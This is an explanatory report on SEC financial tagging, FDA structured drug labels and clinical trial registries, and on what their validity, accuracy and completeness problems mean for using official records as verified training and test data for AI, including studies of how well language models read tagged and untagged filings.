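# What financial tagging, structured drug labels and clinical trial registries teach about building verified data for AI

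## How the three disclosure regimes work and what verified data for AI means

Machine-readable disclosure is information that a law or regulator requires someone to publish in a form that software can read without interpretation. A company's printed annual report also discloses its revenue, but a program has to work out which number that is. If the company attaches a standard tag giving the number's meaning, period and currency, the program can look it up. For about two decades, US regulators have required something like this for company accounts, official drug labels, and the plans and results of clinical trials.

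AI developers are interested in these records because they need correct facts, both as training examples and as answers to grade models against. Official records contain a great many facts, are free to download, and come from parties legally required to report them accurately. They have also existed long enough for outside researchers to have checked their quality.

### A revenue figure at the SEC

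Suppose Northfield Tools, an invented manufacturer listed on a US stock exchange, takes in $412 million from April to June 2026. It must report that figure to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets. The company's accountants write the quarterly report. Then someone in the finance department, or an outside firm, tags it in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), the standard for attaching computer-readable tags to figures in company reports.

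A tag is a label on one reported fact, taken from a taxonomy, the official dictionary of tags and the relations between them. The preparer looks for the tag whose definition fits the line in the accounts. This takes some judgment, because companies word their accounts as they like and the US taxonomy has more than one tag for revenue, including a general one and a narrower one for revenue from contracts with customers. The SEC's *Interactive Data to Improve Financial Reporting* (2009), the rule that made tagging compulsory, gives the example of a company that writes "gross margin" where the taxonomy has "gross profit". Because the two terms mean the same thing, the company must use the standard tag and change only the displayed wording. The regulation now in force, the eCFR's *Interactive Data File submissions*, lets a company create a custom tag "if and only if" the taxonomy has no appropriate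 tag. Finally, the preparer records the period, the unit and the scale. Accounts usually print figures in thousands or millions, so if the page shows 412.0 in millions, the preparer has to tell the software to multiply by a million.

The 2009 mandate followed a voluntary program that had run since 2005 and drawn about a hundred companies. It first applied to companies with more than $5 billion of publicly held shares, for periods ending on or after June 15, 2009, and to the smallest companies two years later. At first the tags sat in a separate file beside the readable report, so every number appeared twice. In June 2018 the SEC voted 4 to 1 to require Inline XBRL, and the largest class of companies had to switch for periods ending on or after June 15, 2019, according to XBRL US's *Read the Inline XBRL Rule* (2018). Inline XBRL puts the tags inside the readable document, which removes the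 separate job of checking one copy against the other, according to the SEC's *Inline XBRL Filing of Tagged Data* (2018).

Software does most of the checking. When a report arrives, the SEC's electronic filing system, EDGAR, applies validation rules, which are automatic checks that a record must pass or that flag it as suspect. Under the 2009 rule, a major error made EDGAR hold back the tagged file but accept the rest of the report, and a minor error held back nothing. No outsider, including the company's auditor, has to confirm that the tags are right. The officers who certify the report do not certify the tags either, an exclusion the SEC defended as a balance between cost and accuracy. When the SEC invited comments on its Inline XBRL proposal in 2017, several accounting and investor bodies asked for audits of the tags and stricter validation rules. Workiva, a software company, replied to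 the same proposal that nobody can audit tags, because the choice of a tag is subjective and no accounting standard governs it. The SEC declined to require either audits or stricter validation in its final rule of 2018.

The company is legally responsible for its tagging. During a company's first two years of tagging, an honest mistake did not count against it if it corrected the mistake promptly. This protection ended for all companies on October 31, 2014. The tagging rule requires only that each tagged item reflect the same information as the readable report. Whether Northfield really earned $412 million is a question for the accounting rules and the auditor. Anyone can read the tagged data on the EDGAR website or download it in bulk.

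### A dosage section at the FDA

A prescription medicine in the United States comes with prescribing information, a long document for doctors that sets out what the drug is for, how much to give and what can go wrong. The manufacturer drafts it, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews it before approving the drug. A structured drug label is this document in a format called Structured Product Labeling (SPL).

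The legal basis is a December 2003 regulation that requires companies to submit the content of labels electronically. At first, companies could submit PDF files. According to the FDA's draft guidance for companies, *SPL Standard for Content of Labeling Technical Qs & As* (2009), the agency's drug center began accepting only SPL on October 31, 2005, and its center for biological products did the same on October 15, 2008.

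Every section in an SPL file has a code. The code for dosage and administration is 34068-7, so a program can find the dosing instructions for a thousand drugs by looking up the same code in each file. The instructions themselves are ordinary prose. Some subsections also have a heading but no specific code. The FDA's *Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC)*, which lists the codes, tells companies to mark a subsection on dosing for patients with kidney impairment as "unclassified", because the specific code for kidney impairment belongs to another part of the label. A program that relies on codes alone cannot tell what kind of text the subsection contains, though a doctor can tell from its title.

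The FDA's system checks each label file on arrival. According to the FDA's implementation guide, the file must be well formed, its codes must contain no spaces, and its version number must be higher than that of any earlier version of the label. Rules like these can catch a version number that is out of order, but not a dose entered as 50 milligrams that should have been 5.

FDA reviewers do read doses when they approve a drug or a change to its label, but companies submit the public file later. In its 2009 guidance, the FDA asks companies to send the final version preferably within 14 days of approval. The agency then passes the file on for posting online without notifying the company, and it advises companies to check that the right version appears. FDA staff had been correcting some coding errors in these files, but the agency announced in the same guidance that they would stop once companies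 moved to the next release of the format.

The public can find the files on DailyMed, a National Library of Medicine website, and through the FDA's own search tools. The library does not review SPL content before publishing it, according to its *DailyMed Overview*. On its search tool FDALabel, the FDA warns that it has not verified the files' contents and that they may differ from the latest approved label. Some of those differences are legitimate, since a company may strengthen a warning while the agency is still reviewing the change. Many products have no individually approved text to compare with, because the FDA does not review and approve most over-the-counter drugs, as it notes on its label repository. In June 2026, FDALabel held 100,766 labels for human over-the-counter drugs and 59,274 for prescription drugs and biological products.

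A central premise of drug law is that the manufacturer "bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times", according to the official summary of *Wyeth v. Levine* in U.S. Reports. Wyeth, the maker of the anti-nausea drug Phenergan, argued that it could not have added a stronger warning about one way of injecting the drug without breaking federal law. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2009.

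### A primary outcome on ClinicalTrials.gov

A trial registry is a public database that records a clinical trial's plan at the start and its results later. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 and is also run by the National Library of Medicine. Section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 made registration a broad legal duty. In September 2016, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule, in force since January 2017, that specified the required entries and extended the results-reporting duty to trials of products that the FDA has not approved. The law covers most trials of FDA-regulated drugs, biological products and devices, but not the earliest phase of human testing.

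The trial's record is written by what the law calls the responsible party, which is either the sponsor, often a company or university, or a lead investigator whom the sponsor designates. For a new blood-pressure drug, the responsible party must register the trial within 21 days after the first patient enrolls. The record must include the primary outcome, the measurement named in advance as the main test of whether the treatment works. This entry has a name ("change in systolic blood pressure"), a description of how the researchers will measure the outcome ("average of three seated readings") and a time point ("12 weeks").

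Researchers should fix the main outcome in advance because trials measure many things. Suppose a drug does nothing and researchers test twenty independent outcomes, each with the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Researchers who chose their main outcome after seeing the data could report that one and play down the other nineteen. A dated public entry lets a reader notice outcome switching, which means reporting different outcomes from those on the register or ranking the same ones differently.

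The entry is only weakly machine-readable, because there is no taxonomy of outcomes and the responsible party types free text into the fields. Software can easily find the primary outcome, but a person or program has to interpret both texts to decide whether it matches the one in a journal article.

Automatic checks catch empty or inconsistent fields. Then, unlike at the SEC, library staff read the submission for apparent errors and contradictions, such as an outcome without a time point. They do not have the patients' records, and their review does not establish that a result is true. The responsible party may later edit the entry, including the primary outcome, but earlier versions stay public on the site. Results are due within a year of the final data collection for the primary outcome, with some permitted delays. The statute forbids false or misleading entries and lets the FDA seek fines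 for these and for missing results.

### Validity, accuracy and completeness

In all three regimes the automatic checks mostly test one property of a record, while most users care about another. Here is what a program might extract from Northfield's quarterly report:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Company | Northfield Tools |
| Tag | Revenues |
| Period | April 1 to June 30, 2026 |
| Unit | US dollars |
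| Value | 412,000 |

This record has formal validity because it follows the required format and can pass the validation rules. It lacks factual accuracy because its contents are not true of the company it describes. The company took in $412 million, but the preparer set the scale to thousands instead of millions. The readable page still shows 412.0 under the heading "in millions", so a reader has no reason to suspect an error. A rule that adds up the income statement would catch the mistake if only revenue had the wrong scale, but not if the preparer applied that scale to the whole statement, because the totals would still match.

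A report can meet every filing requirement and still give a wrong figure for a bank's loans. In 2009 the SEC cited the experience of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator. After the FDIC required tagged reports, the share of bank reports that failed to fully meet its filing requirements fell from 30 percent to zero. This impressive gain in compliance is not evidence that the figures became more accurate.

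A record can accurately reproduce a document that is itself wrong. Suppose that Northfield's preparer gets the scale right, but $30 million of the sales never took place. The tag then matches the report, but the report is false. Anyone who calls a record accurate therefore has to say what they compared it with. The nearest comparison is the readable report for a tag, the approved label for a label file, and the trial's protocol (its full written plan) for a registry entry. Checking against the underlying facts, such as the actual sales, the drug's actual effects or the patients' actual blood pressure, takes far more work.

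Completeness is a property of the whole database, which is complete when it contains every record it should. Inspecting the existing records is not enough to establish this, because one also needs an independent list of the records that should exist. Suppose ten trials test a drug, five find a benefit and five do not, and four of the trials that found no benefit never report their results. Every record in the registry may be valid and accurate, yet five of the six trials with reported results favor the drug, compared with five of all ten.

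### Verified data for training and for testing

A verified dataset is one whose entries somebody has checked by a stated method against a stated standard. The same ten thousand drug records could be checked by software against the format rules or by two pharmacists against the approved label, and the two checks give very different assurances. Certification also requires a responsible body to state that the dataset meets a published standard, and the FDA's notice on its label files is nearly the opposite of such a statement.

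AI developers use such data as ground truth, the answers they treat as correct, in two roles. The first is training, which adjusts a model's internal settings, example by example, to bring its outputs closer to the answers supplied. One wrong record among a million usually makes little difference, and errors in different directions partly cancel out, but errors with a common cause do not. If hundreds of companies misuse the same tag in the same way, a model that learns from their filings will learn the misuse as correct usage.

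In testing, developers keep the model's settings fixed and compare its answers with a key, so a wrong entry in the key directly affects the score. If a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 50, a model that answers every question correctly scores 950. A second model, trained on data from the same source as the key, might have picked up half of the source's mistakes. It would give the right answer to 975 questions and the key's wrong answer to the other 25. It would score 975, ranking above the model that made no errors. A flaw shared by training and test data can therefore go unnoticed or even look like skill. A test set is usually much smaller than a training set, so checking it by hand is more practical and there is less excuse for not doing it.

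Statutes govern tagged accounts, drug labels and trial entries, and an identifiable party must answer for each record. Few AI datasets have both safeguards. Still, companies file tags that do not match their accounts, researchers report outcomes other than the ones they registered, and some trial results never appear. A legal duty to publish therefore does not guarantee accurate or complete records, and certifying data for AI probably will not either.

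## Three views of official data as a foundation for AI

How much the flaws in official records matter for AI depends partly on what developers could use instead. Organizations that maintain data standards think official structured data is the best foundation available, despite its errors. Campaigners for open trial results, and some scholars of disclosure law, think that putting information in a required format gives little reason to believe it. Many companies that have to tag their accounts think that AI can now read ordinary documents and that tagging should end.

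The standards organizations and the companies argue almost entirely about company accounts, while the campaigners draw their examples from medicine. Someone who doubts the contents of official records could still want them tagged, or could want the tags removed.

### Structured data as the best foundation

The main advocates of official structured data are XBRL International, the non-profit that develops the XBRL standard; its American counterpart, XBRL US; and the Data Foundation, a Washington non-profit that promotes open government data. They argue that a number in a printed table needs interpreting, and that an AI system can sound just as confident when it interprets the number wrongly. In *Beyond the Hype*, Turner (2025), who runs XBRL International, describes asking an AI search tool how much Amazon spends on research and development, a figure that Amazon does not disclose. The tool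 seemed to use only the visible text of filings and other people's commentary. It offered either an outside estimate or the probably much larger amount that Amazon reports for technology and infrastructure. A program that looked for a tagged research figure would find none, provided Amazon had tagged its accounts correctly. Newer tools may avoid this mistake, but Turner also values tags because they let a user settle a disputed answer by tracing each number to one fact in one official filing.

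A tag also has an author who is responsible for it. CoreFiling, a company that sells tagging software, describes tagging as the preparer's explicit declaration of what a number means. If Northfield Tools tags $412 million as revenue and the figure belongs under another heading, the error is Northfield's, but if it publishes only a PDF and an investor's software picks the wrong line, the error is the investor's. CoreFiling describes this shift as "misrepresentations become misinterpretations". The argument is weaker than it sounds in the United States, because nobody there has to certify or audit the tags. CoreFiling also argues that AI training depends on experts continuing to tag. The systems that suggest tags today learned from human experts' choices, and if the experts stopped, later systems would have to learn from the output of earlier ones and mistakes would accumulate.

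The records are also free. In a June 2026 comment on the SEC's strategic plan, XBRL US (2026) credited the agency's 2009 mandate with producing "a vast historical pool of structured, AI-ready company data".

Records from different agencies are harder to combine. Joining the SEC's data on a bank to the FDIC's requires establishing that both describe the same bank, and names are unreliable for this. In the 2008 financial crisis, regulators struggled to add up exposures to failing firms because their systems identified firms inconsistently, according to the Data Foundation's *FACT SHEET* (2026). Congress took up this problem in the Financial Data Transparency Act, which became law on December 23, 2022, and required federal financial regulators to agree on common data standards. Nine agencies, including the SEC, the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury, published a joint rule in the Federal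 Register (2026) on June 25, 2026.

The most concrete part of the rule is a set of common identifiers. The agencies chose the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that anyone may use for free, for companies and other legal entities. They also chose international codes for swaps, other financial instruments, dates and currencies, and American code lists for states and countries.

The agencies were less specific about formats. As far as practicable, a format should make data searchable and machine-readable, include machine-readable definitions, link each item to the reporting requirement behind it, and be free of proprietary restrictions. XBRL and several other formats can meet these criteria, including PDF with a suitable schema (a formal description of how the data are arranged).

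The Data Foundation had asked the agencies to require XBRL-based formats by name. It also regrets that they adopted no common taxonomy. The agencies doubted that good data depended on a particular taxonomy, "given that the use of any taxonomy would further this objective". That argument is questionable if the aim is to pool data, because two agencies could each define an overdue loan precisely but differently. A model trained on their combined records would then learn the same term with two different meanings.

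The rule took effect on October 1, 2026, but it changes no company's reporting duties until an individual agency acts, according to the SEC's *Financial Data Transparency Act Joint Data Standards* (2026). Seven of the nine agencies must now write their own rules, and the standards in them must take effect within two years of the joint rule. As of June 9, 2026, none of the seven had proposed one. Each agency may tailor the common standards or adopt different ones, and the Act does not require any of them to collect or publish anything new. Some participants in the municipal bond market have already objected, telling the agencies that federal data standards would infringe states' rights and impose costs without funding. Some also read a 1975 law as making any such standards voluntary for cities and other issuers.

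Ashley Nelle-Davis, a vice president of the Data Foundation, described the reaction to the rule as "muted celebration" in FedScoop's *After financial agencies' 'Herculean effort' on joint data standards, the wait begins*. She expects errors to remain in the data but thinks standards will help people review them faster. This claim is more defensible than saying that official data is right. Turner also accepts that AI tools will need ways to avoid facts that companies have tagged wrongly. XBRL US (2026) acknowledged in a March newsletter that "structure alone isn't enough", because AI systems also need a clean and predictable taxonomy.

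These organizations gain from mandates. XBRL US is funded partly by membership fees, and the president of a filing-software company chairs one of its committees. The Data Foundation and its coalition members campaigned for the Act. CoreFiling would have far fewer customers if tagging were voluntary.

### Why a required format does not make the content true

The sceptics of official data reason from incentives, roughly as follows:

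1. The party that a record describes usually writes the record.
2. The checks on arrival compare the record mostly with rules about form, and seldom with the thing it describes.
3. When a record affects its author's income or reputation, some authors will shape it, by choosing what to report, how to word it or whether to report at all.
4. Records that matter to their authors will therefore contain errors and gaps that favor those authors and that the checks miss.

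The first two premises fit all three American regimes, even though people review labels and trial entries. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and the best evidence for it comes from clinical trials. TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for the publication of trial results, quotes the FDA's 2026 statement that "far too often, companies are suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results" in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026). The group thinks deliberate concealment is less of a problem at universities, where researchers simply gain little from writing up a treatment that did not work. Whatever the motive, the failures are missing from the data, and an AI system trained on the remaining results would overrate the treatments.

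The same premise is much less persuasive for tags. Nobody gains by tagging revenue in thousands when the readable page correctly gives it in millions. A company that doesn't want to be compared with its rivals may have some reason to prefer a custom tag, but otherwise, on this argument, we should expect careless errors in tagged accounts and self-serving gaps in trial results. The gaps are worse for training because they all bias the data in the same direction.

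Economic theory helps explain when self-reporting deserves trust. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that under certain conditions even voluntary disclosure will be nearly complete. Suppose ten firms sell products whose quality runs from 1 to 10, and buyers assume a silent firm is average, at 5.5. The firms rated 6 to 10 then gain by disclosing. The remaining silent firms average 3, so those rated 4 and 5 disclose too, and this continues until only the worst firm stays silent.

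The result holds only if buyers know which firms have not disclosed and firms cannot lie. Trial registration helps with the first condition, because once a trial is registered, anyone can see that its results are missing. No format can prevent lying, because a false statement can be entered in the same fields as a true one.

Readers also have to act on what they learn. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared American transparency policies and concluded that they work when people use the information in ordinary decisions and disclosers notice and respond. One success they cite is restaurant hygiene grades, which diners see in the window as they choose where to eat. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are far more pessimistic. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they argue that a mandate succeeds only if lawmakers, disclosers and readers all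 perform well, and that readers mostly ignore or misunderstand what they receive. Software eases the reading problem, since a program can process a hundred thousand labels in an afternoon, but it doesn't stop disclosers from leaving things out.

Research on XBRL gives the sceptics only partial support. The SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress* (2026) cites studies suggesting that tagging made accounts easier to process and so led investors and analysts to watch companies more closely. Companies responded by giving more figures and reporting earnings more consistently, which is the kind of response that Fung, Graham and Weil describe. The report also lists contrary findings, including on whether tagging made accounts more comparable or reduced the advantage of better-informed investors.

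But if companies change their reports because machines read them, they can also make them worse. The psychologist Donald Campbell warned in the 1970s that the more people rely on a measure to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. Certified data for AI would come under the same pressure, because once doctors or investors use AI systems that treat a record as the correct answer, the record's author has more to gain from shaping it.

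TranspariMED has an interest too, though not a commercial one. It exists because trial results go missing, and it campaigns for more pressure on sponsors. The FDA has reason to stress the sponsors' conduct because, according to TranspariMED, it had never fined one for failing to report. Neither wants to abolish the registry. Their complaint supports better checking and enforcement, and it applies equally to ordinary PDFs, which companies also write about themselves.

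### Tagging as a cost without a future

On March 10, 2026, the Financial Accounting Standards Advisory Council discussed the case against tagging. The council advises the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that sets American accounting standards and maintains the tagging taxonomy. Lugo reported the discussion for a Thomson Reuters news service in *As AI Advances, XBRL Faces Fresh Questions Over Cost and Value*.

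Daniel Murdock, chief accounting officer of the cable company Comcast, asked whether companies and investors still use XBRL in the same way now that AI can read untagged filings. Joe Holmes, his counterpart at the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific, recalled that a year earlier the question had been whether XBRL was "old tech", and he thought the answer would eventually be yes. Tagging takes time and money, and Holmes expected a hard cutoff at which it would no longer be worth the expense.

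FASB's chair, Richard Jones, then described a demonstration by a large investment firm that had built an internal tool to collect and compile financial data without XBRL. Jones leads the body that maintains the taxonomy, so the story did not obviously serve his interests. It suggests that at least one wealthy firm finds it practical to work without tags, but it does not show how often the tool makes mistakes or whether a small investor could afford one.

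Yin Luo, vice chairman of Wolfe Research, which sells research to investors, took the other side, saying that XBRL would be "far more accurate" for retrieving data and that investors want every company to follow exactly the same tagging process. Investors can easily ask for more because they get the tagged data free.

European business groups want tagging abolished now. Listed companies in the European Union must tag their consolidated accounts under rules drafted by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). The Federation of German Industries (BDI), which represents more than 100,000 businesses, answered an ESMA consultation on extending those rules. Its *Reply form* (2025) called XBRL, the tagging format, "completely unsuitable" for its legal purpose and urged its immediate abolition for all reporting.

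Deutsches Aktieninstitut, a German lobby group for capital markets, set out a fuller case in *Why iXBRL Reporting Requirements Should be Removed* (2025). In its members' experience, investors prefer PDFs and already have the main figures from earnings announcements before the tagged report appears. The group argues that the tagged figures are not really comparable, because even audit firms interpret the same tags differently. It adds that a company with correct accounts can face legal risk over a technical error in a tag, such as a wrong scale or sign. In its view, investors would lose no information if the requirements were removed, because companies would still have to publish the same reports, and AI tools can already analyze them with or without tags.

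The two sides disagree widely about how much time tagging takes. Deutsches Aktieninstitut estimates an average of 50 working days per company per year for financial data alone, whereas ESMA estimated two and a half days for each report after the first. In the United States, SEC staff estimate 53 hours of a company's own time per filing, or about 26 working days a year for a company with four tagged reports. A survey of 26 companies by XBRL US found an average of about 22 hours per filing, or 11 days a year for four reports. The lowest figures come from the authority that drafts the European rules and an organization that promotes the standard, and the highest comes from a group lobbying against the rules.

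A simple calculation shows what Holmes's cutoff would require. Suppose that tagging a company's reports costs *c* a year, that *n* people use the tagged data, and that each saves *b* a year by not having to extract and check the figures. Tagging is worthwhile overall if *n* × *b* is greater than *c*. The SEC has estimated that large companies spend between $5,000 and $30,000 a year on outside services and software. At $30,000 and with a thousand users, tagging is worthwhile if each user saves more than $30 a year, leaving aside the company's own staff time. Better AI reduces *b* by making extraction cheaper and more reliable, but it should also reduce *c* by suggesting the tags. The German associations in effect claim that *n* is close to zero, which is hard to reconcile with what Luo told the council, though he was speaking of American filings.

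Companies pay for tagging while others get much of the benefit, so they would have reason to oppose it even if it were worthwhile overall. A firm that can build its own extraction tool might gain if smaller competitors lost the free tags. In a more cautious proposal quoted by CoreFiling, the German auditors' institute asked for AI text tools to be evaluated, and for the tagging of sustainability reports to end if the tools are good enough. German auditors charge for the required checks of tagged files, so the proposal went against at least one of their interests.

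So far the objectors have not won. ESMA planned no changes to its technical rules or taxonomy in 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ESMA publishes XBRL taxonomy files in European Single Electronic Format*. In the United States, the SEC has asked whether it should fully exempt the smallest companies from XBRL. XBRL International's *XBRL US warns against rolling back digital disclosure* (2026) reports that XBRL US opposed the idea in a letter, arguing that these companies already have the systems in place and that investors have few other sources of information about them.

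The case against tags is harder to apply to medicine. AI could still read companies' annual reports if companies stopped tagging them, but many trials would have no public document at all if sponsors stopped filling in trial registries.

### What the evidence would have to settle

Some of this dispute is about who should pay for data that other people use, which evidence cannot settle, but much of it is about facts. The companies' case depends on whether AI now reads an untagged report as reliably as a tagged one. The standards organizations' case depends on whether automatic checks catch the errors that would mislead a user, and the tagged accounts filed since 2009 are the best place to test this. Drug labels raise the separate question of whether an official file matches the approved text and the medicine it describes.

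Clinical trials offer the most direct test of the sceptics' argument from incentives, because anyone can compare the outcomes researchers registered with the ones they later reported. It also matters how many legally required results go unreported when the regulator seldom punishes the omission. AI developers need to know whether their own datasets and benchmarks fail in similar ways, since the lessons might otherwise apply only to regulated industries. If they do, the remaining question is what a certificate would have to cover before anyone could rely on it, including who corrects the answers after it is issued.

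## Does tagged data still help AI that can read ordinary documents?

Marcelo Farr, William Johnson, Ariel Markelevich and Alexis Montecinos tested whether an AI model reads company accounts more accurately when the figures are tagged. They took a random sample of 5,000 annual reports filed with the SEC between 2014 and 2023 and asked a language model for 26 accounting measures, such as total assets and current income tax expense. The model worked from plain text, HTML (the web-page format of the readable report) or XBRL. Markelevich (2025) summarized the results on the XBRL US website, and *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* (Lugo, 2026) added the overall rates.

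| Wrong answers | Plain text | HTML | XBRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All measures | 18.24% | 15.75% | 9.19% |
| Main financial statements | 16.99% | 14.70% | 9.46% |
| Notes to the accounts | 29.19% | 28.45% | 7.37% |
| Scale errors only | 8.16% | 5.81% | 0.11% |

Tags helped most in the notes, the pages of detail behind the main statements, where they cut the error rate by about three-quarters. But only about a tenth of the answers can have come from the notes, because the overall error rates are so close to those for the main statements. The model's mistakes came more often from taking a real figure from the wrong line or getting its scale wrong than from inventing a figure, which it seldom did. It made more mistakes with large and complex companies.

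### Where the advantage comes from

A model reading an untagged report has to connect Northfield's 412.0 with the words "in millions" at the top of the table. As Markelevich explained to Lugo, XBRL amounts are in "raw dollars", so a model reading the tagged version receives 412,000,000. The person who tagged the report has already applied the scale for every later reader, and if they made a mistake, all of those readers receive the wrong amount.

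Most of XBRL's overall advantage comes from having fewer scale errors. If the scale errors in the table are shares of all answers, as they seem to be, subtracting them leaves error rates of about 10.1 percent for text, 9.9 percent for HTML and 9.1 percent for XBRL. A model that reliably accounted for the words "in millions" would therefore close most of the accuracy gap between untagged and tagged reports.

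Markelevich told Lugo that a newer version of Google's Gemini made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML, when the team repeated the analysis, but he gave no figures. His summary describes the original model only as an "untrained LLM", presumably one without extra training on accounts. It was probably an earlier Gemini, and since the results were out by July 2025, it is well behind current systems.

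The reference answers apparently came from commercial databases, which often rearrange companies' figures into their own categories. The researchers may therefore have marked some answers wrong even though they matched what the companies reported. This could explain part of the 9 percent error rate that remained with XBRL.

A more serious objection is that an XBRL file partly supplies the answer. To find total assets in a text, a model must locate the right table, row and column and work out the scale. In the XBRL file, it only has to match the question to an entry labeled "Assets" with a date and a dollar value. The comparison is fair for deciding whether companies should keep tagging, because tags are meant to do that work in advance. It is weaker evidence for XBRL as a format, since a plain list of the same figures might have helped just as much.

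Du and Tang (2025), in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*, tested that possibility. They asked six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, 432 questions about company reports. Each answer was either a single figure, such as net income, or a simple ratio. Each model answered every question several times, with the evidence in a different form each time. An answer counted as correct only if the value and unit were right and the model cited evidence for every figure it needed.

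| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Passages of the HTML report found by keyword search | 47.2% |
| Passages found by a search that keeps table rows intact | 58.8% |
| All of the report's XBRL facts | 94.2% |
| Only the facts needed, as text | 99.5% |
| Only the facts needed, as XBRL | 99.6% |
| Only the facts needed, as a plain list without the taxonomy | 99.3% |

The models answered twice as many questions correctly with the full set of XBRL facts as with keyword search. But once they had exactly the facts they needed, the format made no practical difference. Even allowing for the margin of error, any advantage of XBRL over text was less than half a percentage point. The models were not relying on memory. When Du and Tang replaced the real figures with altered ones and left the originals in as decoys, accuracy was 99.5 percent with both text and XBRL.

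Tags are still useful. The text with only the needed facts averaged 14 words, so somebody had already found each figure and established what it meant, which is most of the work of tagging. But the 47 percent reflects the limits of keyword search as much as those of AI. The search missed a necessary figure for 17.6 percent of the questions, and the models declined to answer another 22.5 percent. A system that can read the whole report, or search again after a failed attempt, should do considerably better even without tags.

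A small British pilot found a much narrower gap. Tesseract's *Does structured data actually help AI read company accounts?* (2026) compared three formats of the same annual reports, from three companies, using one mid-sized open model. When asked to extract a figure, the model was right in 40 of 45 attempts with XBRL, 39 with text from a PDF and 36 with HTML text. The one-answer difference between XBRL and PDF is too small to base a policy on, particularly as the answer key came from the XBRL facts themselves. Supplying every fact also made the XBRL prompts 2.9 times as long as the document text.

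### Models that assign the tags

If companies stopped tagging, could AI do it for them? *FinTagging* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on annual reports from 142 companies. One subtask was to find the figures that need tags and give the type of each, such as an amount of money or a percentage. The other was to choose the right tag for each figure from the 17,688 in the US taxonomy. Because no model could usefully consider that many at once, a search program first picked 200 candidates.

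DeepSeek-V3 did best on both. It found 84 percent of the figures, but about 41 percent of the entries it listed were wrong. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed figures and wrong entries, was 0.69 out of 1. It chose the right tag only 18.9 percent of the time.

Errors accumulated when a model had to do the whole job. DeepSeek-V3's overall accuracy was 10.7 percent. It rose to 18.9 percent when the researchers supplied the correct figures, but only to 21.4 percent when they also guaranteed that the right tag was among the candidates. That last gain is oddly small, given that the search program had been leaving the right tag off the list about two-thirds of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that telling similar tags apart is hard even with perfect search.

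Turner called the findings sobering, citing a best accuracy of 17 percent from the paper's first version. They are sobering for anyone who hopes to replace companies' tags with automatic ones, but they are much weaker evidence about whether AI can read a report, because a model can find a company's total assets without choosing among thousands of similar tags. The models were also graded mainly against the tags that companies chose. Human reviewers checked a sample, but if choosing a tag is as subjective as Workiva told the SEC, some of the models' "errors" were reasonable alternatives.

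These results are also old, since the strongest models tested, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, date from 2024. Other work on tagging is no more current. *XBRLTagRec* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) presented a new tagging method that still used ChatGPT-3.5 to make the final choice. A current model might assign tags far better.

### Tests on newer models

*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on recent models. It tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 540 questions about SEC filings, which the models read as untagged text. For each figure a model reported, a program first checked whether the digits matched the cited filing, then whether the figure referred to the company, item, period, unit and scope the model had given.

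On financial statements, 98.2 percent of Claude's scored figures and 99.3 percent of GPT's passed the second check, compared with 92.5 percent of DeepSeek's. So the two stronger models rarely misdescribed a figure they took from an untagged statement. These percentages cover only scored figures, so they don't measure how many of all the questions the models answered correctly. Across the whole benchmark, Claude and GPT declined to answer more than a sixth of the items, and the program could not score over a third of the figures Claude wrote. The scoring is also imperfect, since a financial analyst who reviewed a sample found a somewhat lower overall pass rate.

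The models did much worse on Form 13F, in which investment managers list their shareholdings. GPT-6 Astra answered 256 when asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. One firm in the group held that many, but the whole group held 2,854,645. On questions about such groups, fewer than half of each model's figures passed the second check, although the test covered only nine groups. Managers already file these lists in a structured format with a separate field for each item, but the total depends on a rule about which affiliated firms to count, and no label on a single row contains the answer.

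Small models still struggle with ordinary accounts. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested ten open models that can run on one consumer graphics card, using 1,000 questions about recent filings, each with three pages of text. The best model answered 82.7 percent of the answerable questions correctly at the first attempt, and the worst 17.1 percent. Many organizations use small models because they can run them on their own hardware, so tags may remain useful to them for longer.

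None of this measures how much tags help the strongest models of late 2026. Zhu and colleagues say they have not tested whether tags would help, and the experiments that compare tagged with untagged reports used older or smaller models. *XBRL in the Age of AI* (Vakilzadeh, 2025) proposed a suitable test, which would give the same model XBRL data, commercial databases and raw filings in turn. The slides contain hypotheses and an expected ranking, with XBRL first, but no results. XBRL US (2026) nevertheless cited the presentation as showing XBRL's advantage.

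The choice between tagged and untagged reports may also matter less than it did, because Inline XBRL puts the tags inside the document that the AI reads. Tauriello (2026), a vice president of XBRL US, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to collect a medical company's tax figures using only the SEC's website. The model couldn't get them from the SEC's data service, so it extracted them from the tags in the reports and listed the source of each. Its results nearly matched those from XBRL US's database. This shows that a model able to read ordinary documents can also use the tags in them, but one demonstration on one company is weak evidence of reliability, and Tauriello notes that doing this on a large scale would take a lot of computing power.

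### Checking an answer against its source

Tags may also help people check an AI system's answers, as Turner argues. XBRL International describes each fact as "company-verified and fully traceable back to its source". "Company-verified" overstates the checking, since American companies don't have to have their tags audited, but traceability is a real advantage. If an AI system wrongly reports Northfield's quarterly revenue as $412,000, a simple program can look up the tagged figure and reject the answer.

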